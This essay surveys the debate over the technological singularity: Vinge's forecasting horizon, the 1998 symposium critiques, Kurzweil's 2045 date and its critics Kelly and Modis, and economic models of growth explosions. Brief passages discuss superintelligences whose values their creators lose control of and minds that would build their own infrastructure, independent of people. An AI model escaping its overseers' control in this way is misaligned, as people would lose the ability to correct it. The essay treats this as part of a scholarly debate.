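The comparison with a black hole fails because the limit of what someone can forecast moves with the forecaster, as the horizon at sea moves with a ship. All distant observers can agree on the position of a black hole's event horizon, and a traveller who gets there crosses it. In forecasting, nobody in 1993 could have said much about the software of December 2026, while a programmer in November 2026 could say a good deal about it. Two people forecasting on the same day can also have different limits, if one works in a laboratory and the other has never used a computer. "Unpredictable" therefore describes a relation between a forecaster and a future, not a condition the world could be in at some date.

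The horizon can also move closer even if nothing about the future changes. According to Vinge, science fiction writers once set their unimaginable civilisations millions of years ahead, but later found that even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie past the horizon. They had started to take smarter minds into account and realised that they knew less than they had thought.

Vinge had an answer to the idea that the prediction horizon would keep receding. He expected the new era to arrive within a month or two of the first superhuman mind, or perhaps within a day or two. People would then have little time to learn anything, and a forecaster who could once see ten years ahead might see only to the end of the week. That would matter a great deal to anyone making plans, but the horizon would still differ between forecasters and still move forward a day at a time.

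### The 1998 symposium

Conversations about the singularity tended to wander too far to test the idea, so the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to critique it in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, including physicists, philosophers and novelists. Vinge replied to each, and a two-week public discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Vinge noticed that, unlike most people he met, these commentators mostly accepted that machines could match human minds. They objected instead to his claim that the results would be unknowable.

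Alexander Chislenko wanted to replace the word "singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer, can be entered at many points and has an "ever-elusive position". He added that most people had already reached the point at which they could no longer understand where civilisation was going, which would make the date of the singularity differ from person to person.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom found three claims in Vinge's writing, which he called Verticality (extremely rapid progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability, and asked which of them belonged to the definition of the singularity. If the first two came true and the third did not, would there have been no singularity, or one that Vinge had misdescribed? Bostrom considered this a purely verbal question but wanted it answered so that people would stop talking past one another.

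Vinge replied that rapid progress was only a plausible side effect. He reduced his idea to two points, that superhuman intelligence seemed likely if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second is much milder than an opaque wall, since people can still predict a good deal about something they find harder to understand. His reply does not settle Bostrom's question, because he did not say whether superhuman minds that people understood fairly well would count as a singularity.

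**Could people understand such minds?** Vinge compared people facing a superhuman mind to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, whereas people have general language and logic, which let them grasp almost anything explained in enough detail. He added that human groups already manage systems that no single member understands. He expected no sharp horizon, only a view that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual". Damien Sullivan argued similarly that a superhuman mind would differ from ours as a computer with a lot of memory differs from one with little, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

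Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He had even come to think it more plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's but would have extraordinarily good intuition to draw on. Hanson's point is convincing about explanation but less so about forecasting. Many people who could not have guessed a grandmaster's moves can follow the grandmaster's commentary after the game. Similarly, if superhuman minds explained themselves, we might understand each change shortly after it happened and still fail to predict the next one.

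Critics also attacked the fifth step of the argument, that superintelligent minds would determine everything. The philosopher Max More thought that a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations, so even a sudden leap in intelligence would change the world gradually. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". The physicist Michael Nielsen doubted that great intelligence implies a wish to run everything, and pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president. People and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly need different things. If AI settled into a niche of its own, large parts of human life might be no harder to predict than before.

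Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria. But he told the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on the people they left behind. The slowdown More describes would last only as long as they did depend on people. More and Vinge disagree about how fast the world would change, and either could be right whether or not "singularity" is a sensible description.

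Nielsen argued that some things would stay predictable, because predicting an event only requires reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. Before the American election of 1996, for example, observers could not be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but they had good grounds to expect it. The laws of physics also allow predictions, since they rule out many futures. Relativity gives strong reasons to think that no mind, however intelligent, will send signals faster than light. In 1982, physicists used facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can evidently discover new limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about future politics or economics, which are hard enough to forecast now.

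Bostrom made a bolder prediction, that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent agents competed, people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. Hanson made a similar argument from selection, since in a competition the minds that are good at surviving and spreading become common, whatever else they think about. Bostrom suspected that there might be no such competition, in which case this kind of argument would not apply. Even then, he thought, one could ask what values the superintelligence would have, because it would probably arrange the matter within its reach to suit them. He described each set of values as leading to an "attractor", a condition in which the world would eventually settle. Because an attractor is an end state, it is a far better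 candidate for a definite state of the world than a point past which people cannot predict.

He was confident because he assumed that a superintelligence would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. By 2014 he was much more worried about such mistakes. If the creators lose control of the superintelligence's values, we cannot use what they wanted to predict which attractor the world will reach.

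Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with most of the others, arguing that everything people assume about the future rests on evolution, everyday physics or game theory, and that none of these would hold after the singularity. Asked what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Yet he also made a specific forecast, of a last sunrise before the Earth and the sun became material for computers. Vinge was no more consistent, since his 1993 essay describes minds after the singularity that copy and merge parts of themselves over very fast networks. Neither could keep to the strong claim that the future after the singularity is unpredictable and still say anything interesting about it, which was roughly Hanson's complaint. Hanson thought the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for people who might otherwise have worked on the subject.

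The two sides moved closer once they set aside the word "unknowable". On the second day of the public discussion, Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge did not mean the word literally and found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later, in a message that Hanson quoted on the list, Vinge repeated his two points and added that they left the form of the world afterwards "not at all specified or restricted!" Vinge, who popularised the term "singularity", meant this as an invitation to speculate, but he was also stating plainly that his singularity does not describe a state of the world.

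### Ordinary ignorance and a horizon with a cause

A defender of Vinge can accept that all forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look and still argue that the singularity is special, because there the obstacle is smarter minds. We can't forecast the exact weather a year from now for a different reason. AI Impacts explains that chaos theory shows no intelligence can reliably predict certain things if it starts with even a small uncertainty. This limit would also apply to a superintelligence, so it is one more fact we know about the world after Vinge's singularity.

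Vinge, by contrast, gives a particular cause for the limit on prediction, the arrival of superhuman minds, so his claim could turn out to be false. Forecasts should become worse than usual after that arrival, and worst in the fields where those minds are furthest ahead. Someone could test this by scoring forecasts made before and after, field by field. But the test needs a date for the arrival, which would be a fact about the world even if people predicted its consequences surprisingly well.

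In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of the word. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers based his account on a moderate sense, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, as I. J. Good had suggested. This sense does not require a point past which people cannot predict, or any infinite quantity.

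Chalmers's argument concerns three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI will exist within centuries, and that AI+ and then AI++ will each follow within decades, unless a disaster or a decision to stop intervenes. He concluded that the world will cross a threshold, and discussed what might happen afterward, from cures for disease to human extinction.

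Chalmers gave levels and rough dates, so critics could use numbers to argue with him. Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to be interesting, since human intelligence was growing anyway and would eventually reach the same level. In a reply to 26 commentaries on *The Singularity*, Chalmers pointed out that scores on intelligence tests rise by about three points a decade. Three centuries of that would add 90 points, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence devised by humans would be biased towards human abilities. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. That is a fair defence of the argument's importance, but nobody has a scale that gives sensible scores to mice, people and machines, so nobody could yet say what day AI++ arrived. A better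 test could fix that problem, but it could not make Vinge's prediction horizon the same for everyone.

Bostrom eventually gave up the word "singularity". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) complained that people had used it in many different senses and that it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings had no bearing on his argument, so he wrote about an "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence" instead. He had not become more sceptical about the change itself. In the same chapter, he compared human-level AI to a station where the train might not even slow down, and argued that the risks would deserve the utmost seriousness even if the probability were only moderate.

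## Kurzweil's 2045 and the search for a special point on an exponential curve

Unlike Bostrom, Ray Kurzweil kept the word "singularity", and he dated it to 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the Singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He did not specify how fast the change must be, but he said growth rates would always be finite. By mid-century, growth would still look vertical to anyone with a purely biological brain.

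Kurzweil's forecast rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that progress speeds up because each generation of technology helps people build the next. In 2005 he thought that the rate at which people replace one basic technical approach with another was doubling every decade, and that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. He expected this to continue until intelligence had "saturated" the matter and energy near the Earth, meaning that it used them for computation about as well as physics allows. Intelligence would then spread outwards. Saturation would be close to an end state, at least locally, but the Singularity, as he defined it, comes long before saturation.

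### From the price of computing to a date

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation behind 2045. With the estimate for a single brain added, it runs as follows:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For ten billion people, a round figure, that makes 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
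3. The world will by then spend $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines will therefore supply 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all human brains together.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so each year's new machines will supply a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil did not count the early 2030s as the Singularity, because he thought that adding computing power equal to all human brains each year would not expand our intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds this puzzling, since it is unclear why the first doubling of humanity's total brainpower would leave life much as it was. A billionfold increase might still be a sensible upper limit for when something disruptive must have happened.

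The choice of a billion has a large effect on the date. If computing power doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, so two people who use the same curve but disagree about whether a thousandfold or a millionfold increase is enough will date the Singularity a decade apart. At that rate, a billionfold increase would take thirty years and arrive in the early 2060s. Kurzweil expected it by 2045 because he thought the growth rate itself would keep rising. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) acknowledged his own part in this, writing "I set the date for the Singularity".

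The billionfold level is at least a threshold that someone could check by adding up the computers sold in a year. But this would only show when hardware reached a certain quantity, and human life might be transformed well before or after that. In the same questions and answers, Kurzweil also wrote that the Singularity arrives when technical progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow, which will happen sooner for some people than for others. In an invented dialogue in the book, a woman asks how she will know that the Singularity is upon her. Kurzweil tells her it is coming when she has a million emails in her inbox, and they go on to discuss how she will keep up.

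### What changed by 2024

In a sequel, Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), kept the date and altered most of what surrounds it.

| | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2045 | 2045 |
| What the Singularity is | A period of very rapid change | An event, in which people merge with AI |
| Size of the change | Machine intelligence created that year is a billion times all human intelligence | People extend their own minds "many millions-fold" |
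| Computing per dollar doubles | About every year | About every sixteen months |
| The curve turns steep | About 2005 | Early 2020s |

Kurzweil changed his wording in stages. In *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* (Galeon and Reedy, 2017), he still spoke of a billionfold increase but already described it as people multiplying their own intelligence by merging with machines. By 2024, he expected to do this by connecting brains to artificial neurons in the cloud. He also called "singularity" a metaphor for our inability to comprehend such a radical shift, and repeated that nothing would become infinite.

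Kurzweil also kept his forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, human judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people, and the machine passes if the judges cannot tell which is which. This forecast is far more definite than the one for 2045 because people can run the test, although they have to agree on its rules first.

Kurzweil reports that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, so critics who expected the trend to collapse were wrong. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in eighteen years, whereas doubling every year would have given a factor of about 260,000. Growth was slower than he had forecast and the size of the promised change is different, but he has kept the date at 2045. In 2024 he showed an NZ Herald interviewer the chart of computing power per dollar and gave its steady diagonal line as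 the reason humanity was only twenty years from the Singularity. A straight line on such a chart shows how fast computing improves, but nothing about the line distinguishes 2045 from any other year.

### Why every date looks like the bend

In 2005, Kurzweil thought that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and, soon afterwards, explosive. In 2024, he put the start of the steep part in the early 2020s. Kevin Kelly's 2006 objection in The Technium, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, explains why the knee moved. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards "just about now" whenever anyone draws it.

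The mathematics takes two lines. Let f(t) = Ae^(rt) be any quantity that grows exponentially, and move s years along the curve:

f(t + s) = Ae^(r(t + s)) = e^(rs) × f(t).

The later stretch of the curve is the earlier stretch multiplied by the constant e^(rs). Anyone who draws a chart scales the vertical axis to fit the latest value on the page, which cancels the constant. The two charts are then identical except for the dates along the bottom.

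Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, and two people each plot it on a sheet ten centimetres tall, one with a graph ending in 2026 and the other with a graph ending in 2046.

| Height of the curve | Chart ending in 2026 | Chart ending in 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 2006 | 2026 |
| 3 mm | 2016 | 2036 |
| 1.25 cm | 2020 | 2040 |
| 2.5 cm | 2022 | 2042 |
| 5 cm | 2024 | 2044 |
| 10 cm | 2026 | 2046 |

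On the first chart, the line stays near the bottom until about 2016, bends around 2020 and then climbs steeply. On the second, it rises by less than the thickness of a pencil line up to 2026, and the bend comes around 2040. The quantity grows by 41 per cent every year on both charts. Kelly added drawings by Philip Winston, who extended such a curve ten years at a time and showed that each stretch that had looked vertical became part of the flat section. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve becomes a straight line with no bend.

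This is an objection to the description, and it would hold even if Kurzweil were right about every invention he foresaw. Kelly also objects to the predictions themselves. He doubts that superhuman AI would make people immortal. He asks whether humans are smart enough to build minds that can build better ones, since a chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant and still cannot make anything smarter than itself.

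His last argument, which he considered the most important, was that people inside a great transition cannot perceive it and can recognise it only afterwards. He describes a caveman who excitedly announces that they are using words to the others around the fire, who are baffled. The argument is persuasive for language, which presumably developed over many generations, but less so for changes that take a few years, because people can remember what life was like before. Garry Kasparov, for example, knew at the time that a computer had beaten him at chess.

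### Milestones and memory

Kurzweil also offered as evidence a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall roughly along a straight line. Kelly treats this line as exponential growth, but exponential growth produces a straight line only when the time axis is linear. On the countdown chart, a straight line at 45 degrees means that each gap between events is a fixed share of the time left until the present. The gaps shrink like the doubling times in hyperbolic growth, and the events cluster at the date from which Kurzweil counts backwards.

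Such a line is easy to produce. The gap after an event cannot be longer than the time since the event, so no point lies above the diagonal. If the gap is at least a tenth of that time, the point lies no more than one power of ten below the diagonal, a small distance on an axis that covers about nine powers of ten. Any list with a few entries for every tenfold step back in time will therefore look fairly straight. Evenly spaced events, such as one per century, would give a flat line, so the slope does carry information, though it may be information about what people remember.

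Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing Kurzweil's chart in 1800 (Franklin actually died in 1790) and concluding that the singularity was due at once. The idea can be tested with a list of milestones that Kurzweil used, which includes writing, Greek democracy, the fall of Rome, the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution. Each of the four gaps between these milestones covers 41 to 63 per cent of the time from the earlier milestone to 2000. If the end date is 1800 instead, the range is 45 to 93 per cent, and the two patterns would be hard to tell apart on a logarithmic chart. The blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line forward from its last event to the present and found that the singularity should already be happening.

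The list came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2005), his review of the book, faulted it for loose definitions, unchecked data and missing estimates of uncertainty. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) was just as frank about the milestones he had collected himself. He had gathered 302 milestones from fifteen lists and grouped them into 28 clusters. Only twelve of the lists were independent. One came without dates, which Modis supplied, and another consisted of his own guesses. A biology professor had posted one of the sources online as a class assignment.

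Kurzweil argued in his defence that the fifteen lists, compiled by different people, all show the same acceleration. Averaging them removes individual quirks but not a bias the compilers share. If events fade from memory as they recede, people in any century will see milestones cluster near their own time. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker illustrates this bias with a game of naming one real person from each century, working backwards. Most players manage the nineteenth century easily and run out somewhere before the fourteenth. Becker also notes that Kurzweil's own list leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics, the railway and the germ theory of disease, and that its biological entries follow the ancestry of human beings, as if humans were the goal of evolution. Modis had come to suspect a similar bias after someone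 told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on the list.

The chart does not support Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, although technology clearly changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age. Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important and that the shorter the gap after a milestone, the more change it brought. When he fitted an exponential to change per milestone, the next ones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 they would come every six days, and within another year there would have been infinitely many. A logistic curve fitted the same record slightly better and put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. The past data could therefore hardly distinguish runaway acceleration from change that was already slowing down.

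### The logistic curve

The argument that Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, called his simplest and most fundamental is that all real exponential growth is the early part of a logistic curve. On such a curve, a new product sells fastest when many people own one and can recommend it while many others still do not. The logistic equation expresses this as

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M),

where X is the quantity, M is its ceiling and α is its growth rate at the start. While X is tiny the bracket is close to 1, and growth is almost exactly exponential. At half the ceiling the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and at the ceiling growth stops. The solution is

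X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − tₘ))),

where tₘ is the date on which X reaches half of M.

Someone who mistakes the early part of the curve for a true exponential will overestimate X, at first by very little. If X has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is too high by a fraction p/(1 − p) of X's actual value.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Exponential too high by | Growth still to come |
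|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 5% | 20-fold |
| 10% | 11% | 10-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 25% | 33% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

Modis considers exponential and logistic curves clearly distinguishable once they differ by 15 per cent. By then, a quantity that started at a millionth of its ceiling will have doubled seventeen times, with fewer than three doublings left. If each early doubling takes two years, the quantity will have looked exponential for about 34 years and will reach half its ceiling less than six years later. In Modis's historical example, an exponential fitted the total amount of American oil extracted from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did, and the two curves separated only afterwards.

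He then used the curve to argue that nothing like Kurzweil's Singularity could happen this century. He reasoned that a process that has reached less than a tenth of its ceiling cannot yet affect society seriously, and compared it to a tree still young enough for a rabbit to eat. If people already feel a trend's effects, then by his reasoning it can grow by only about seven to fourteen times its present level.

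This rule is much weaker than the equation. How much something affects people depends on its size, and they may not know how far it is from its ceiling. One of Modis's own curves, fitted to world population since the time of Christ, levels off at 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75 per cent. The six billion people alive in 2000 were about a third of one per cent of that, and they had already affected the planet a great deal.

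Modis's ceilings have also tended to be too low. He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for the time being at 33 per cent of the population, yet by 2024 most of the world's people were online. In 2012 he thought the number of transistors on a chip could grow perhaps another eightfold. Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on a different measure, computing per dollar, which at the rate he reports grew about three-hundredfold between 2012 and 2023. Modis also calculated that the pace of change in the world had peaked in the mid-1990s, which is hard to believe now that AI systems write essays and computer code. Forecasting a ceiling from the early part of a logistic curve is about as risky as forecasting a date from an exponential, because the early data contain almost no information about M.

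### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil agrees that individual technologies follow S-curves, but he argues that a new one takes over when the old one levels off, so the overall trend stays exponential. Engineers built computers from electromechanical relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, and computing per dollar kept rising through every change. He accepts that the whole sequence must level off too, but expects that long after 2045, because the laws of physics permit far more computation than anyone does today.

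Modis answers that successive S-curves usually fit inside a larger one that itself has a ceiling. Becker objects that nobody can guarantee the next technology will arrive on time. Until about 1830 nobody could reliably travel faster than a horse. Trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets then raised the speed record roughly exponentially until 26 May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at 24,816 miles an hour. Nobody went faster for the next half-century, so a forecaster in 1969 who expected another S-curve to continue the trend would have been wrong.

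Computing has so far kept up better than speed did, which supports Kurzweil on this point, but past successful replacements are little help in predicting when the next one will fail. Even if he is right and the exponential continues for centuries, Kelly's two lines of algebra would apply throughout, and no date on the curve would differ from any other. The logistic curve is more definite than the exponential in this respect, because its midpoint stays in the same place however one draws the chart.

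### What could make a date special

Kelly's proof covers only exponential growth. On a hyperbola, the percentage growth rate rises as the critical date approaches, so moving along the curve does more than rescale it, and two observers at different dates could tell their charts apart. The growth rate of Kurzweil's preferred "double" exponential also rises, which distinguishes one date from another. But that rate itself grows exponentially, so Kelly's argument applies to the rate, and there is still no bend.

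A date can also be special because of something other than the curve. Kurzweil tells a parable about a man whose lake has lily pads on less than one per cent of its surface. The pads double every few days, and when he returns from a few weeks' holiday, they cover the lake and his fish are dead. Kurzweil uses the story to show that exponential growth is deceptive. But the day the lake filled up was special because of the lake's size, and could not be picked out from the number of pads alone. The owner could have worked out the day in advance by measuring the lake. As Becker remarks, the lake also limits the growth, since the pads cannot cover more than all of it.

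Kelly's conclusion that the singularity is "meaningless" therefore goes too far if it covers every possible event along an exponential curve. When Kelly reposted the essay in 2026, he added a note calling the singularity "an ongoing illusion" that will always seem about to happen, even if the shift has already taken place. A commenter, Michael, replied that the argument works for smooth exponentials but not for phase transitions, in which the underlying variable changes smoothly while the rules of coordination change abruptly. Water in a freezer cools steadily past 0 °C, and nobody could tell from the cooling rate alone that ice would form there.

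Kelly conceded the point. He believed the original singularity was a phase transition of this kind, and that people later confused it with an intelligence explosion, which is only one way to reach such a transition. He admitted to the same confusion and thought "we would do better to unravel the two". He added that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the singularity that others predict.

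The concession makes a special date possible again but doesn't identify one, because neither Kelly nor the commenter named an observation that would show the rules of coordination had changed.

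## The economic singularity: definitions, tests and bottlenecks

Economists have tried to identify observations that would show a singularity had arrived or was on its way. They define an *economic singularity* as a change in how fast total output grows, which can be tracked in the output figures governments publish every quarter. Some have also worked out what should happen to prices, wages and investment before a singularity, and have looked for those signs in American data.

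### Two kinds of explosion

In their 2019 book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones give two precise definitions of the economic singularity. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every point in time. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

A Type I explosion follows in their model if machines take over every task in the production of goods. The supply of workers then no longer limits output, which depends only on the stock of machines, K, and on how much a unit of that stock produces in a year, A:

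Y = AK.

If the economy invests a share s of its output in new machines, and a share δ of the old ones wears out each year, the stock grows at the rate sA − δ. With A itself improving at a rate g, output grows at the rate

g + sA − δ,

which rises for as long as A does. To take some invented numbers, suppose that a year's output is worth a third of the machines that produce it, that people invest 20 per cent of output, that 5 per cent of the machines wear out each year and that A improves by 2 per cent a year. On the day machines take over the last task, the economy is growing by 3.7 per cent a year. After 35 years it grows by 10 per cent, after 70 years by 24 per cent and after 105 years by 50 per cent.

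This explosion is a process. The economy has a definite level of output and rate of growth on each day, but no day is the singularity, for much the same reason that Kurzweil's double exponential has no bend. The only date that stands out is the one on which machines take over the last task. An economy in which machines can do every job would be a state of the world, and it could last. But that state is the cause of the explosion, and in the example growth is ordinary on the day the economy reaches it.

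A Type II explosion follows if machines also take over research. Output is then invested in machines, machines produce ideas, and ideas raise output, which is Sandberg's knowledge equation with capital added. This feedback produces a finite-time singularity, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date, so a Type II explosion does not describe a state of the world, for the same reason that the 1960 population equation does not.

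Aghion and his coauthors noticed that people who predict a date for the singularity disagree about whether growth will start to accelerate on that date or become infinite. They read Kurzweil as expecting acceleration and Vinge as predicting infinite growth, although Vinge denied that anything had to become infinite.

*Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek's survey of economists' models, adopts the two types and adds two less dramatic possibilities. AI might lower the growth rate, or raise it permanently to a new level, as the Industrial Revolution raised global growth from near zero to more than 2 per cent a year. Few people would call a permanently higher rate a singularity, but it is more definite than either explosion, because statisticians could measure it one year and find it unchanged ten years later.

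### How infinite computing could merely double output

Whether growth explodes depends largely on how well machines can substitute for other inputs to production. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution* between two inputs. If computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, and firms respond by using 2 per cent more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only half a per cent more, it is one half.

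Suppose that output depends equally on computing, C, and human labour, H, with an elasticity of one half. The standard formula then makes output the harmonic mean of the two:

Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/H).

If H and C both start at 1, output is 1. As computing improves, 1/C shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches Y = 2H. Even infinitely productive computing therefore only doubles output, because people still have to do their share of the work. Labour is the *bottleneck*, the slow-improving input that limits output however fast the other input improves. The next table compares this case with higher elasticities.

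| Computing (labour stays at 1) | Output, elasticity ½ | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | just under 2 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Without limit | 2 | Without limit | Without limit |

The first doubling of computing has a similar effect in all three columns, so a modest improvement is little evidence of which column describes our economy. After a hundredfold improvement, computing's share of income also differs widely between the columns, at 1 per cent if the elasticity is one half, 50 per cent if it is 1 and 91 per cent if it is 2.

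When the elasticity is above one, labour also stops being essential. With no workers, output in the last column would be a quarter of C, and in the other two it would be zero. An explosion comes when people spend the output on more machines, which can then produce more without more workers. A high elasticity alone does not cause one, since output in the table is finite for any finite amount of computing.

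The gain from removing the limit on one input depends on how much the economy spends on that input. If the elasticity of substitution between inputs is one half, increasing the supply of an input that receives a share s of all spending can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − s). For an input that receives 2 per cent of spending, an infinite supply would raise output by about 2 per cent.

Aghion and colleagues connect this to the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services, which improve slowly, grow. In one of their simulations, almost complete automation produces no growth explosion. Machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, so automation approaches 100 per cent. Yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income,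 because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

If the elasticity is exactly one, however, output can become infinite in finite time when machines do only half the tasks in production and half of those in research, provided that new ideas raise output strongly enough. Philip Trammell found and corrected a mistake in the original proof of this result.

Even if machines did everything, other limits might remain. New ideas might become harder to find for any researcher, human or not. In the chapter's analogy, AI "may resolve a problem with the fishermen" without changing what is in the pond. Physical laws also limit some essential processes, such as generating electricity from heat. Calculation has become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly and economic growth has not accelerated. If each invention were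 replaced almost immediately, companies would earn nothing from the human research that inventions still required, and might stop paying for it.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

Shortly after Kurzweil's book came out, the economist John Quiggin made a similar argument based on demand. Computing power was then doubling about every two years, a rate that makes it a thousand times cheaper after twenty years. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2005) pointed out that this could have two very different effects. Computers might do mostly what they already did, at almost no cost, and computing would then contribute less and less to growth. Or digital technology might take over one activity after another, as it had with music and photography, and those activities would start to improve as fast as computers.

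Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand for computing, which is the percentage increase in the amount people buy when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose computing starts at 3 per cent of all spending, its price halves every two years and spending on everything else stays the same.

| Elasticity of demand | Computing bought after 20 years | Spending on it | Share of the economy |
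|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 32 times as much | 1/32 of the original | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | Unchanged | 3% |
| 1½ | 32,768 times as much | 32 times the original | About 50% |

In the bottom row, computing makes up half the economy and becomes 41 per cent more productive every year, so overall productivity would be rising by about 20 per cent a year. In the top row, computing's share of the economy has fallen almost to zero. Growth stays at its familiar rate of about 3 per cent only if the elasticity is very close to one, which economists call a knife-edge result.

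Quiggin doubted that the bottom row would amount to Kurzweil's singularity, but he thought a few years of growth at 70 per cent, the pace digital communications had reached around 1990, would make most economic calculations irrelevant. He expected the top row to end in "something close to a stationary equilibrium", because productivity elsewhere had been slowing for decades.

He also looked for a reason the elasticity might stay near one. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power, so exponentially cheaper computing yields only steady progress. In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), Quiggin called such problems "polynomial", and a reader objected that exponentially cheaper computing would bring much faster progress on a polynomial problem. Quiggin agreed he was wrong. The argument still works for problems whose computing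 requirements rise exponentially, but nobody has shown that most of the economy's problems are like that.

Quiggin reposted the review twice in 2026. The first repost, *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), appeared in October, subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". In November, the introduction to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) applied the argument to AI models, whose price per unit of text has fallen steeply while demand has grown fast. If superintelligent agents are developed, Quiggin expects AI to take over the economy. If AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics, he expects most of the money invested in giant data centres to be lost. He finds the second outcome a bit more plausible but thinks nobody can tell for sure.

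The elasticity is a useful summary of the question but doesn't answer it, because the elasticity can change as computers become able to do more. Each time AI learns a job that only people could do before, people have a new reason to buy computing. An elasticity that stayed near one while computers could not write software or prove theorems is therefore weak evidence of its value once they can.

### Nordhaus's tests

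William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) turns the question of substitution into a set of measurements. Nordhaus first circulated the paper in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published it in a journal in 2021. His model produces a Type I explosion. In a typical simulation, the number of workers is constant, machines improve by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, although workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates because machines produce more machines while labour matters less and less.

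In the paper, Nordhaus uses the word "singularity" inconsistently, to mean the point at which people make no difference to economic performance, growth without an upper bound and, when he adds up his results, economic growth above 20 per cent a year. A statistical office could put a date only on the 20 per cent threshold. An economy growing at that rate doubles in less than four years.

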